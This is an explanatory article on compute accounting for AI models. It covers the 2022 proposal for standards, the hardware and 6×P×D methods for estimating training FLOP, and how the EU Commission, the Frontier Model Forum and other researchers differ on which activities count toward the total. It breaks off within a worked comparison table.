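# Compute accounting: standard rules for reporting the computation used to train AI models

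## The 2022 proposal for compute accounting standards

Compute accounting means recording, calculating and reporting the computation behind AI models by stated rules, so that people can compare figures from different organisations. "Compute" means both the processing work that computer chips do and the chip capacity that does it. Around the end of November 2022, Krystal Jackson, Karson Elmgren, Jacob Feldgoise and Andrew Critch published an opinion piece, *Compute Accounting Principles Can Help Reduce AI Risks*, in the online outlet Tech Policy Press. Jackson, Elmgren and Feldgoise worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Critch was an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. They wanted AI to have accounting standards for compute, as finance has for money, so that organisations could manage their compute budgets by established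 good practice and society could oversee AI responsibly across the economy.

### Compute, FLOP and capability

Most modern AI models are neural networks, which use a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the parameters on data to improve the outputs. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each about the length of a short word or less. Training involves arithmetic with the parameters for each token, so the amount of computation grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

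Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one arithmetic step on a number. Chip speed is measured in a confusingly similar unit, FLOP per second. Training totals normally exclude the compute used for inference, which means running a finished model for its users.

Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2023), in *Please Report Your Compute*, estimated that training took about 700,000 FLOP for the Perceptron, a learning machine from 1958, and up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, almost twenty orders of magnitude more. By their figures, training compute doubled every 20 months at first and every six months once deep learning arrived. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, found that one of the largest models of 2020 took 600,000 times as much compute to train as the 2012 model that popularised deep learning.

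Developers paid for this growth in compute because it improved their models. A larger network can represent finer patterns, and more data gives it more patterns to learn. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships between a model's training compute and its performance, and Sevilla and colleagues call training compute one of the best predictors of performance. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* uses the same link to explain why regulators are interested in compute, because total training compute can stand in for capabilities that are hard to assess directly.

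Training compute is an imperfect proxy because better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations. Jackson and colleagues called it only a "rough proxy". *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates algorithmic advances that help mainly at large scale from those that help at any scale, and concludes that limits on hardware would slow progress but not prevent all gains.

### The argument for a standard

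The 2022 proposal starts from the fact that compute is a business resource, uses a lot of energy, and serves as a rough proxy for capability. Developers, policymakers, academics and civil society groups therefore all have some reason to track it.

By 2022, many large companies had built internal systems to log compute and label it by project, and cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure gave customers tools to track their usage. But each used its own method. The proposal contrasted this with finance, which has Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), the American rules for company accounts. A company can bank with several institutions and still consolidate all its revenue and spending into one set of books, which a lender or investor can compare with another company's. These comparisons build trust, which has economic value.

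Compute had no equivalent standard. Audits and due diligence depend on consistent measurement and record-keeping, but Jackson and colleagues reported that the industry did not measure and record compute consistently, and that in some cases practices differed between divisions of a single large company. So an auditor had no common basis for checking a company's figures, and governments and researchers struggled to study how compute relates to AI's progress and risks.

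The argument is weaker for large companies, because a developer that already logs every job by project can manage its own budget without standard rules. The gains would go mostly to small firms that have no system yet, customers who buy from several cloud providers, and anyone who wants to compare companies.

### Four uses

Jackson and colleagues named four uses for a standard and asked researchers for help with each.

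**Tools for companies.** Small firms could adopt public, vendor-neutral tools instead of building their own, and cloud providers could issue usage reports in one format. The authors asked for more open-source software to do this and admitted that existing software was poorly suited to it. Many tools estimated compute instead of measuring it, and others worked only with one vendor's products.

**Environmental impact.** Compute had become much cheaper, which put resource-intensive projects within reach of more organisations and raised the risk of high emissions. Common records would help to show the trade-offs between energy, compute and performance. The proposal called for research into how much energy each stage of development uses, since developers who published figures for a final training run usually left out the earlier runs and did not consider how the electricity was sourced. Reporting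 is still incomplete in some places. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford's AI energy blind spot* (2026) describes a university that reports energy and emissions in unusual detail but has no separate category for research computing. Even with one, campus reporting would miss work that researchers run on commercial clouds.

**Access to compute.** A common measure would let researchers and industry associations study who has access to compute. It would also help policymakers decide whether to widen access, for example by building on the National AI Research Resource, a US initiative to share computing resources with researchers. The proposal called for research on the barriers to access and on ways to measure disparities. CSET later surveyed more than four hundred AI researchers and found that compute was not their primary constraint, and that more of them named talent than compute as an important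 factor in a project's success. This weakens the assumption that compute is the main bottleneck, but it is little evidence of how compute is distributed, which the proposed records would help measure.

**Risks of scale.** Larger models can show emergent capabilities, which smaller models lack entirely, and some of these may be dangerous. The proposal called for research on how capability grows with compute in different types of model. It also suggested that organisations consider extra safeguards and tests for larger systems, which requires a consistent way of measuring how large a system is. Lawmakers have since taken up this use of compute accounting most directly, through compute thresholds. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance*, object that small models in sensitive settings can also do harm. Better counting would not answer this objection,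 which is about whether compute is a good indicator of risk.

One difficulty goes unmentioned in the piece. The four uses need different records:

| Use | What the record would have to hold |
| --- | --- |
| Tools for companies | Chip time and cost for each project, including inference |
| Environmental impact | Electricity for every run, and where it came from |
| Access to compute | Chip capacity available to each organisation |
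| Risks of scale | Operations that went into one particular model |

These measures can't be converted into one another without further information. Calculating energy use from a FLOP total requires knowing how efficient the chips were, and calculating cost requires knowing what the developer paid for them. A standard that served all four uses would consist of several measures, but the proposal treats it as a single measure.

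### What the proposal leaves out

The 2022 proposal is best read as a request for a standard rather than a draft of one. It calls on standards bodies to bring companies together to work out the rules. It contains no counting rules, formula or threshold, and it does not name a unit of computation such as the FLOP. It also does not propose mandatory reporting or say who would check the reports.

Without these rules, companies that use the same amount of compute can report different totals. Suppose two companies each use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to develop a model, with 3 × 10²⁴ in the final training run and the rest in experiments and abandoned runs. If one reports only the final run and the other reports everything, the second appears to have used two-thirds more compute, although neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Jackson and colleagues' remark about omitted training runs shows that they saw the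 problem, but they did not say which company would be right.

The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, a later essay on AI policy, give an example of such a rule. It starts from one output of a model and traces back to all the digital computations on which that output depended. Companies may not be able to keep the records this requires, but the definition is specific enough for two people to apply it and debate their results.

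### How far the comparison with finance holds

A dollar is the same unit in every division's books. FLOP are the closest equivalent for compute, but an operation can use numbers of higher or lower precision, and a chip's peak speed depends on the precision. Some researchers also count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, which halves the total. A commenter on *The Case for Fine Grained Tracking of Compute for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to FLOP-based accounting more generally, arguing that memory bandwidth and the joint design of hardware and software also determine what a system can do.

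Finance also has auditors. American listed companies must have an outside firm examine their annual accounts, and that firm can check the books against bank statements, which the company did not write. An auditor could use a cloud provider's bill in the same way for a developer that rents its chips. A developer that owns its data centres has no such outside record, and in 2022 no profession existed to examine its logs. There was also no agreed boundary for what those logs should cover, so an auditor would have had no standard to check them against.

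These problems don't invalidate the analogy with financial accounting. Accountants also had to decide what to count, and they still argue over whether to record some spending as an expense this year or as an asset. According to Strategic Finance's *Generally Accepted Algorithmic Principles*, misleading financial reports led to GAAP, and the rules have since made reporting more consistent, transparent and useful, though not perfect. This history suggests that rules can come after the need for them, and that goodwill, which the 2022 proposal relies on almost entirely, may not be enough.

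Compute accounting may resemble carbon accounting more than financial accounting. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) argues for tradable compute permits and concludes from carbon markets that such a system needs a measurable unit, clear monitoring rules, and compliance that is easier than evasion. Carbon accounting uses an agreed convention to convert different gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. A compute standard would need a similar convention for counting operations of different precision.

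Ordinary financial accounting now covers part of the first use. Anthropic's *Compute Accountant* (2026) advertises a job managing the accounting, allocation and reporting of the company's compute costs, as they affect its cost of revenue. Those accounts are in dollars, and chip prices vary with the contract and the hardware, so an outsider could not work out from the accounts how many operations were used to train a model.

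### "Please Report Your Compute"

In 2023, Sevilla and colleagues made a narrower request in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. They asked machine learning researchers to include a FLOP figure in their papers. They found that none of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three major AI conferences in 2021 (ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS) explicitly and unambiguously reported its compute. NeurIPS encouraged authors to report compute, but typically asked only for the hardware and training setup, and did not strictly enforce even that.

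Some of their reasons overlap with the 2022 piece: seeing who can afford to train large models, anticipating new capabilities, and giving regulators information to act on. Others are scientific. Researchers need to know how much computation an experiment takes in order to reproduce it, and they need comparable figures to explain progress. Epoch AI, the research group behind the appeal, stressed that consistent reporting would help separate gains due to scale from gains due to new algorithms, and did not cite energy use as a reason.

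The 2022 proposal specified what to report, which Jackson and colleagues had not done. It called for the total FLOP in the model's final training run, along with the number format, and did not accept training time and a hardware description as a substitute. It also gave conversions for other units. A petaFLOPS-day is roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, and a "multadd", one multiplication and one addition, is about two FLOP.

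The team acknowledged from its own experience that profilers, software that records what a program does as it runs, sometimes overcounted computation and sometimes undercounted it. The team wanted the developers of PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, the main toolkits for building models, to add reliable counters, and offered two ways to estimate the total in the meantime.

Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final training run, which leaves out the runs whose omission Jackson and colleagues had complained about. They acknowledged that including earlier experiments would be more rigorous, but also harder. The narrow figure is defensible for their scientific purposes, because scaling laws relate a model's performance to the run that produced it. It could be badly misleading as a measure of a company's costs or emissions. The appeal also reached only people who publish papers, and a company that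 keeps its training details secret can ignore it without consequence.

### The response of the standards bodies

Jackson and colleagues addressed their request to NIST, the US government's standards institute; ISO, the International Organization for Standardization; and IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards. Four years later, none of them appears to have issued or begun a compute accounting standard. The same appears true of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies.

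The best evidence comes from Casper, Bailey and Schreier's *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025). In July 2025 they knew of only two open sets of guidelines on compute accounting: a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, and part of the EU's draft guidelines on general-purpose AI. Neither came from a standards body. The conclusion about NIST, IEEE and the European bodies rests mainly on that count, which could have missed an early-stage project.

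ISO has come closer, through its joint work with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC's *Overview of machine learning computing devices* (2024) surveys the hardware and its terminology. ISO/IEC's *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025) covers workload, resource use and carbon impact, with potential metrics for them. The closest is probably ISO/IEC's *Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization* (June 2026), a 17-page specification for companies that train models or supply the computing resources. But it covers how to train efficiently, and a company can follow such advice without publishing how much computation it used. Another project, ISO/IEC's *AI and sustainable provisioning of IT and data centres*, is still in preparation. Judging by their stated scopes, none of these specifies which operations to count.

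Even the central term is still loosely defined. In a paper on sustainability standards, the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines "AI compute" as the computational resources, including hardware and software infrastructure, that models require during training, inference, validation or deployment (ITU, 2026). This definition describes a stock of equipment and programs, which is reasonable for planning a data centre, but nobody could use it to calculate the total computation used in training.

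## How to calculate a model's training compute

The closest thing to an official method is the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act. The annex describes two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the chips used and how long they ran, and the other on the size of the model and the amount of training data. Developers may use another method if it is accurate enough.

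### The hardware method

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the run achieved.

One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 GPU-hours to train, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds per hour gives N × L = 7.2 × 10⁸ chip-seconds. At a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip and 50% utilisation, the total is 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP.

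The 50% is an assumption. At 30%, the same GPU-hours would give 6.5 × 10²². No large run gets near 100%, because chips wait for data from memory or from each other, and some calculations can't start until others finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the group fills in its database of models, uses 30% to 50% for large runs. Typical utilization may be lower than these ranges suggest. Training jobs on a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026).

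The formula needs model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the operations the model required per second divided by the peak speed. On many monitoring dashboards, "utilisation" instead means the share of time a chip is busy, and a chip waiting on slow memory can look busy while doing little arithmetic. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) draws this distinction. A developer who enters a dashboard figure of 90% when MFU was 35% will report more than twice the true total.

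L and U also have to cover the same period, or idle time will cause a similar error. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the company Reflection AI, gives a utilisation of 21% for the main training run, or 18% with restarts included. Multiplying the 21% by the full calendar time would overstate the total by about a sixth.

For clusters with mixed chips, the Commission averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changed during the run, it calculates each period separately and adds the results. The average works only if all types ran for the same time at similar utilisation. Otherwise, it is safer to calculate each type separately too. Datasheets can also lead to errors. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some of NVIDIA's listed speeds assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros,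 which Epoch AI considers relevant only to inference.

### The architecture method

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The Commission offers this approximation for large, dense transformers. Most language models use the transformer design, and a "dense" transformer uses every parameter to process every token.

The factor of 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, which turns a token into a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and on the layer's input, which is needed to continue the calculation in the layer before. Each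 of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six.

For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the Commission calculates 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. D is the total number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. In another of the Commission's examples, a model trains on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

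The multiplier of 6 is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions of published models, puts it between 5 and 8. Developers who want more precision can add up the operations layer by layer. The script printed in *Apertus* (2025) does this, and gave 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter version of that open model.

### Where the shortcut fails

**Mixture-of-experts models** divide much of the network into "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, but only 23.4 billion are active for any one token, and its main run covered 23.8 trillion tokens. 6 × P × D gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active parameters and 7.2 × 10²⁵ with all of them. The second figure is more than twenty times the first, and only the second exceeds the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Erben and colleagues and Epoch AI both use active parameters, which is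 correct because an idle expert does no arithmetic. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, which works for the dense models its formula is meant for but greatly overstates the compute of a mixture-of-experts model.

A transformer also compares each token with earlier ones, a step called attention, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. By the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, attention increases the computation by a fraction of roughly context length ÷ (12 × width), where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. At a width of 8,192, a context of 8,192 tokens adds about 8%, and a context of 131,072 tokens more than doubles the total. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses an attention term twice as large, so careful counts of the same model can differ.

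The Commission's footnote on this point compares the context length with the number of parameters, which seems to be a mistake, because Kaplan and colleagues used the model's width. A billion-parameter model would therefore pass the Commission's test even with a context of a billion tokens.

The error is often small because most training uses shorter texts. Only about 5% of the training for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used very long texts. Erben and colleagues compared the shortcut's estimate for that model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

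In **reinforcement learning**, the model generates attempts at a task, and training reinforces the ones that score well. Generating an attempt takes forward passes that 6 × P × D leaves out. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 operations per parameter per token for the forward pass that generates the tokens, 2 for a forward pass through a fixed reference model that evaluates them, and the usual 6 for training. The total is 10, so 6 × P × D would miss 40% of the computation.

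The gap widens when the developer generates more attempts than it trains on. With ten attempts generated for each one used, generation alone takes 20 operations per parameter for every token used in training. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that its search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move, while training on that move took only 10¹¹.

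These amounts can be a significant share of a model's total compute. Reflection AI ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips for four weeks, or 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. If each chip averaged just 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about a tenth of the peak of NVIDIA's older H100, this stage took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three-quarters as much as the main run.

### Choosing a method and checking it

The architecture method suits a dense model whose developer knows the parameter and token counts. The developer can use it before training starts, and can use it to count the operations in each stage of development separately. The hardware method suits unusual designs and complicated training procedures, because it counts chip time regardless of what the chips were doing. For the same reason, it can't easily separate two activities that ran on the same chips. It also can't be used for work that ran on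 another company's hardware.

Experts disagree about which method to prefer. Epoch AI prefers counting operations because outsiders usually have to guess utilisation when they use the hardware method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute calls counting operations more precise and often preferable, but suggests the hardware method for initial assessments. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators, mainly because it is simple and reveals less about how a company trains its models. They also want developers to report both figures, which seems right because comparing them can reveal mistakes in either one.

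The easiest check is to solve for utilisation:

U = (6 × P × D) ÷ (N × L × H)

Utilisation above 100% is impossible, and a figure far outside 20% to 60% needs an explanation. A similar check raises doubts about one of the Commission's examples, a language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the formula 6 × P × D, that total would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the highest figure for any other language model in the annex. Even if the model had trained on that highest figure, 36 trillion tokens, utilisation would be only about 16%. Either utilisation was well below 50%, or the GPU-hours included work other than ordinary training passes on this model.

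A hardware-based estimate that uses the developer's own MFU usually can't serve as a check on the architecture-based estimate. Training software normally calculates MFU from the tokens processed per second and the operations per token, and it gets the operations per token from an architecture formula. Multiplying by that MFU therefore returns the architecture-based estimate, so the two figures agree even if the formula is wrong.

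A real check requires measuring utilisation on the chip. Pedersen and colleagues derive it from hardware counters that record how often the chip's matrix units are active and at what clock speed. For one mixture-of-experts job on 288 chips, the reported MFU was 54% but the counters showed 26%, because the training software had miscounted the operations in part of the model. Counters can overcount, since they record everything the chip executes, including padding and any recomputation, which both rulebooks exclude. For large, well-aligned matrices, padding added 2% to 3% on average.

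Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates usually agree within a factor of two, and would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold would catch a gross error or a large false report, but not a developer who under-reports its total by 40%. Erben and colleagues also suggest combining the estimates with a harmonic mean, which is an odd choice for a regulator worried about under-reporting because it favours the lower estimate. For 6 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵, it gives 8 × 10²⁴.

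### Number formats

Chips can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can do per second. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally, regardless of how many bits it uses.

This rule keeps the architecture method simple because P and D are the same in every format and nobody has to agree on a conversion table. It also has some scientific support. The Forum argues that capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in 32-bit format performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit format with the same FLOP.

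The assumption seems to hold fairly well at lower precision too. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format, with results close to those of an 8-bit version. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares recipes on runs of up to a trillion tokens and finds that some layers still need higher precision to recover accuracy, so 4-bit training is in practice mixed-precision training.

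A FLOP count that treats operations equally at every precision doesn't reflect the savings from lower precision. At the same utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 4-bit format might need a quarter of the chip time of the same run in 16-bit format. As developers move to lower precision, a fixed FLOP total becomes cheaper to reach and a worse guide to cost or energy.

The hardware method still depends on the number format, because H does. Utilisation and peak speed must also refer to the same format. *CCL-Bench 1.0* measures utilisation against the 16-bit peak, so multiplying that percentage by a chip's 8-bit peak would double the total. The uncertainty can be larger when a developer doesn't publish the format. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical model for which the missing details could change the estimate fourfold.

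The rule gets harder to apply when training replaces multiplications with additions that use much less energy, as in experimental 1-bit models. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 could then fall to 0.16, but they get this number by dividing by the energy saved. That weights operations by their energy use, which equal counting is supposed to rule out. Counting the additions performed, as they also recommend, would be more consistent.

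### Error margins

The European Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate within 30% of the reported figure. It expects developers to document their methods, assumptions and uncertainties. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as leaving out embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) or normalisation steps.

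The Commission's 30% margin covers everything that could make the figure wrong, including a poor guess at utilisation, while the Forum's 5% margin covers only deliberate simplifications in the count. The 6% gap for Llama 3.1 would slightly exceed the Forum's margin but fall well within the Commission's.

Near a threshold, a 30% margin of error can leave it unclear which side a model falls on. An estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, covers a range from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which includes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The same is true of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵. A developer whose estimate falls in that range should replace assumptions with measurements where it can, starting with utilisation. If it knows only that utilisation was between 20% and 60%, the midpoint of 40% could be off by half, which already exceeds the 30% margin.

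Outsiders can rarely calculate a model's training compute accurately. Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning it is 90% sure that the true figure is within a factor of about 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively.

### What an outsider can verify

Erben and colleagues also examined how a regulator could check a declared figure. Much depends on which inputs it can see:

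| Input | What an outsider may find | What the developer's records add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and time | Announced cluster sizes; a cloud provider's usage data | Which jobs ran on the chips, and when they stood idle |
| Utilisation | A typical range | Logs for the run |
| Parameters | Counts for models with published weights | Size and active parameters of closed models |
| Training data | Token counts, if published | Tokens and text lengths at each stage; attempts generated |
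| Number format | A guess from the chip and the year | The format used in each stage |

A cloud provider's data is the closest thing to an independent record of a training run, but it gives only an upper bound on the run's size, since the customer may have used the chips for other things. The data is less reliable when the provider and the developer belong to the same company. A developer could also split a run between several providers, so that each has data on only part of it.

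As another check, a regulator can estimate chip-hours from electricity use. But chips may still draw power while they wait for memory, so energy is a poor guide to the arithmetic done. A regulator could also estimate compute from benchmark scores by comparing the model with others whose compute is known, as Epoch AI does for some closed models. If a model performs suspiciously well for its declared total, the developer might have under-reported its compute, but it could equally have had better data or algorithms.

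None of these checks can prove that a figure is true. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's disclosures with one another would not detect fraud, because a dishonest developer can make its numbers consistent. To verify a figure directly, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

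## Which activities to include in the total

A developer that can count operations accurately still has to decide which ones to count. Besides the final training run, it may have run experiments, abandoned some versions of the model, and used other models to write training data. Three sets of rules treat this work differently.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief uses training compute as a proxy for capability, so it leaves out operations that add nothing to the final model. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and the European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, proposes the broadest total, which includes everything upstream of the final AI system except open resources and safety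 work. Its rules are meant to be hard to game, to avoid discouraging safety work, and to work the same way across companies and countries.

| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic data (training data that an AI model generates) | Silent | Private data counts, including discarded samples; public data doesn't | Counts |
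| Training a teacher model | Left out, by implication | Left out | Counts |
| Discarded branches | Left out | Left out if only humans learned from them | Counts |
| Recomputation | Left out | Left out | Counts |
| Safety work | Silent | Safety training counts; evaluations and red-teaming don't | Exempt if it serves safety alone |
| Open resources | Silent | Reused weights count; public synthetic data doesn't | Exempt |
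| Model variants | Report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months | One model, if the same provider developed them from one large pre-training run | Silent |

The Commission's column describes cumulative training compute, which developers compare with the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. For general-purpose models below that level, the Commission uses a narrower total, counting only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. A developer can therefore have two correct EU figures for the same model.

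### Recomputation and discarded branches

The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and calculate them again. Recalculating all of them adds about one forward pass, or two operations per parameter per token on top of the usual six.

The Frontier Model Forum excludes recomputation because it only saves memory and doesn't make the model more capable. Casper and colleagues object that such exclusions let developers shrink their figures. For a measure of capability, the Forum's argument is stronger. If recomputation counted, two developers could train identical models on identical data, and the one with less memory would report a third more compute. But the objection has some merit when a developer uses the hardware method. GPU-hours include recomputation, so the developer has to subtract it, and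 an outsider can't check the subtraction without the run's logs.

Discarded branches, which are versions of a model that a developer trains and then abandons, are a harder case. The Forum leaves them out because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. The European Commission doesn't mention branches by name, but it excludes compute that improves a model only through what humans learn from it, such as compute used for exploratory research.

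Developers can learn a lot from discarded runs. A developer that trains four versions and releases the best one probably has a better model because of the other three. The developer also decides which runs to call discarded. Casper and colleagues consider excluding discarded runs open to gaming too, although their wording is slightly awkward because an abandoned branch isn't strictly upstream of the final system.

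If the developer merges branches instead of abandoning them, the Commission counts the compute used to train all of them. The Forum does the same when the developer combines separately trained models and then trains the result further. This can overstate capability. Erben and colleagues point out that merging two models adds up their compute without a proportional gain in what the merged model can do.

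### Synthetic data

Suppose a developer generates 100 samples with a model, keeps the best 10 for training and deletes the rest. If the data is private, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed all 100 to get the best 10.

How a developer counts synthetic data generation can change the total considerably. A generator with 200 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, at two operations per parameter, so generating 3.75 trillion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer keeps one token in ten and counts only those, it reports 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the real, though extreme, example of Microsoft's phi-4, for which generating synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training.

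The Commission's reasoning about samples would also apply to branches. Picking the best of four training runs is much like picking the best 10 of 100 samples, but the compute for rejected samples counts toward the total, while the compute for rejected runs does not. When a synthetic data experiment fails and the developer discards all the results, none of its compute counts, but keeping even a few samples makes all of it count. A developer could try to exploit this by describing a low-yield batch as one failed experiment and one small successful one.

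The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish this data from other public data. That is reasonable for text that a developer collects from the web. But the exclusion applies regardless of who generated the data, so a developer could apparently reduce its total by publishing the synthetic data it generated. Publishing would also give the data to competitors, which should limit how often this happens.

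The Forum doesn't mention synthetic data. By its own reasoning, it should probably count the compute used to generate that data, since information from the data ends up in the final model.

The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, although they can have a large effect on the final model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited their 2025 gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, to a reward model and a "universal verifier".

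### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. The student can learn from text the teacher generated, or from the scores the teacher gives each possible next token. Epoch AI identifies three uses of compute: training the teacher, running the teacher to produce outputs, and training the student.

Counting only the student's training can give a very low figure for a distilled model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but took only 3% of the compute used to train the original BERT model. Leading developers now commonly use distillation, partly because small models are cheaper to run.

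Casper and colleagues illustrate the loophole with DeepSeek-V3, a language model from a Chinese company. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on outputs from its reasoning model R1, but its published figure for V3 didn't include the development of R1. It is hard to tell how much compute this left out. DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's own base model, so adding R1's full compute would count the base model twice. If the version that taught V3 had the same base, the figure mainly omits R1's reinforcement learning. For R1-Zero, a closely related model, Epoch AI estimates that this stage used about one-fifth of the base model's pre-training compute. An omission of that size matters, but it is much smaller than the teacher model's full compute.

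The Commission's draft guidelines, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025), were ambiguous about whether to count the training of teacher models. Casper and colleagues report that the draft counted teacher models, but that is an interpretation, because the draft doesn't mention distillation or teachers. It counted activities that feed directly into training, such as synthetic data generation, and it counted the training of existing models whose parameters the developer reuses. These rules could be stretched to cover a teacher's training, but a student doesn't need to reuse its teacher's parameters, and the draft excluded activities before the large pre-training run.

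Under the European Commission's final guidelines, developers need not count the compute used to train a teacher model. The Commission doesn't explain why, although it gives a reason for another exclusion in the same list, public synthetic data. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts, doesn't mention a reason either.

Erben and colleagues come closest to an explanation. They would leave out work that developers can reuse in other training pipelines, which fits a teacher model that trains many students but not one that a company builds for a single student and never releases.

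The exclusion covers only the teacher model's training. Compute used to generate private training data with the teacher still counts. Erben and colleagues would also count distillation in which the teacher supplies scores, and the Commission's general rule suggests the same.

The law firm DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that developers of distilled models should include the compute used to create the original, which contradicts the Commission's annex. The confusion may come from a separate rule, under which the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. The Commission gives distillation as one reason for this broad definition, so a distilled version may share the original's obligations even if its own compute total is small.

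**Alternatives to counting the teacher.** A developer may not know how much compute was used to train its teacher model, especially if the teacher belongs to a competitor. Using a competitor's model as a teacher is now also a political issue. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the scrutiny of Chinese developers that reportedly used American models as teachers on a large scale.

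In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose allowing for a compute saving of up to about ten times when a developer reuses a model. This avoids the need to know the teacher model's total compute. But if a regulator always assumed the full tenfold saving, any distilled model above 10²⁴ FLOP would cross the EU threshold, however weak its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure savings.

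### One project, three totals

A hypothetical project shows how much these rules matter. A developer trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, so pre-training takes 6 × P × D = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Amounts in the table are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
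| Fine-tuning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Private synthetic data | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The developer's own unreleased teacher | – | – | 8.0 |
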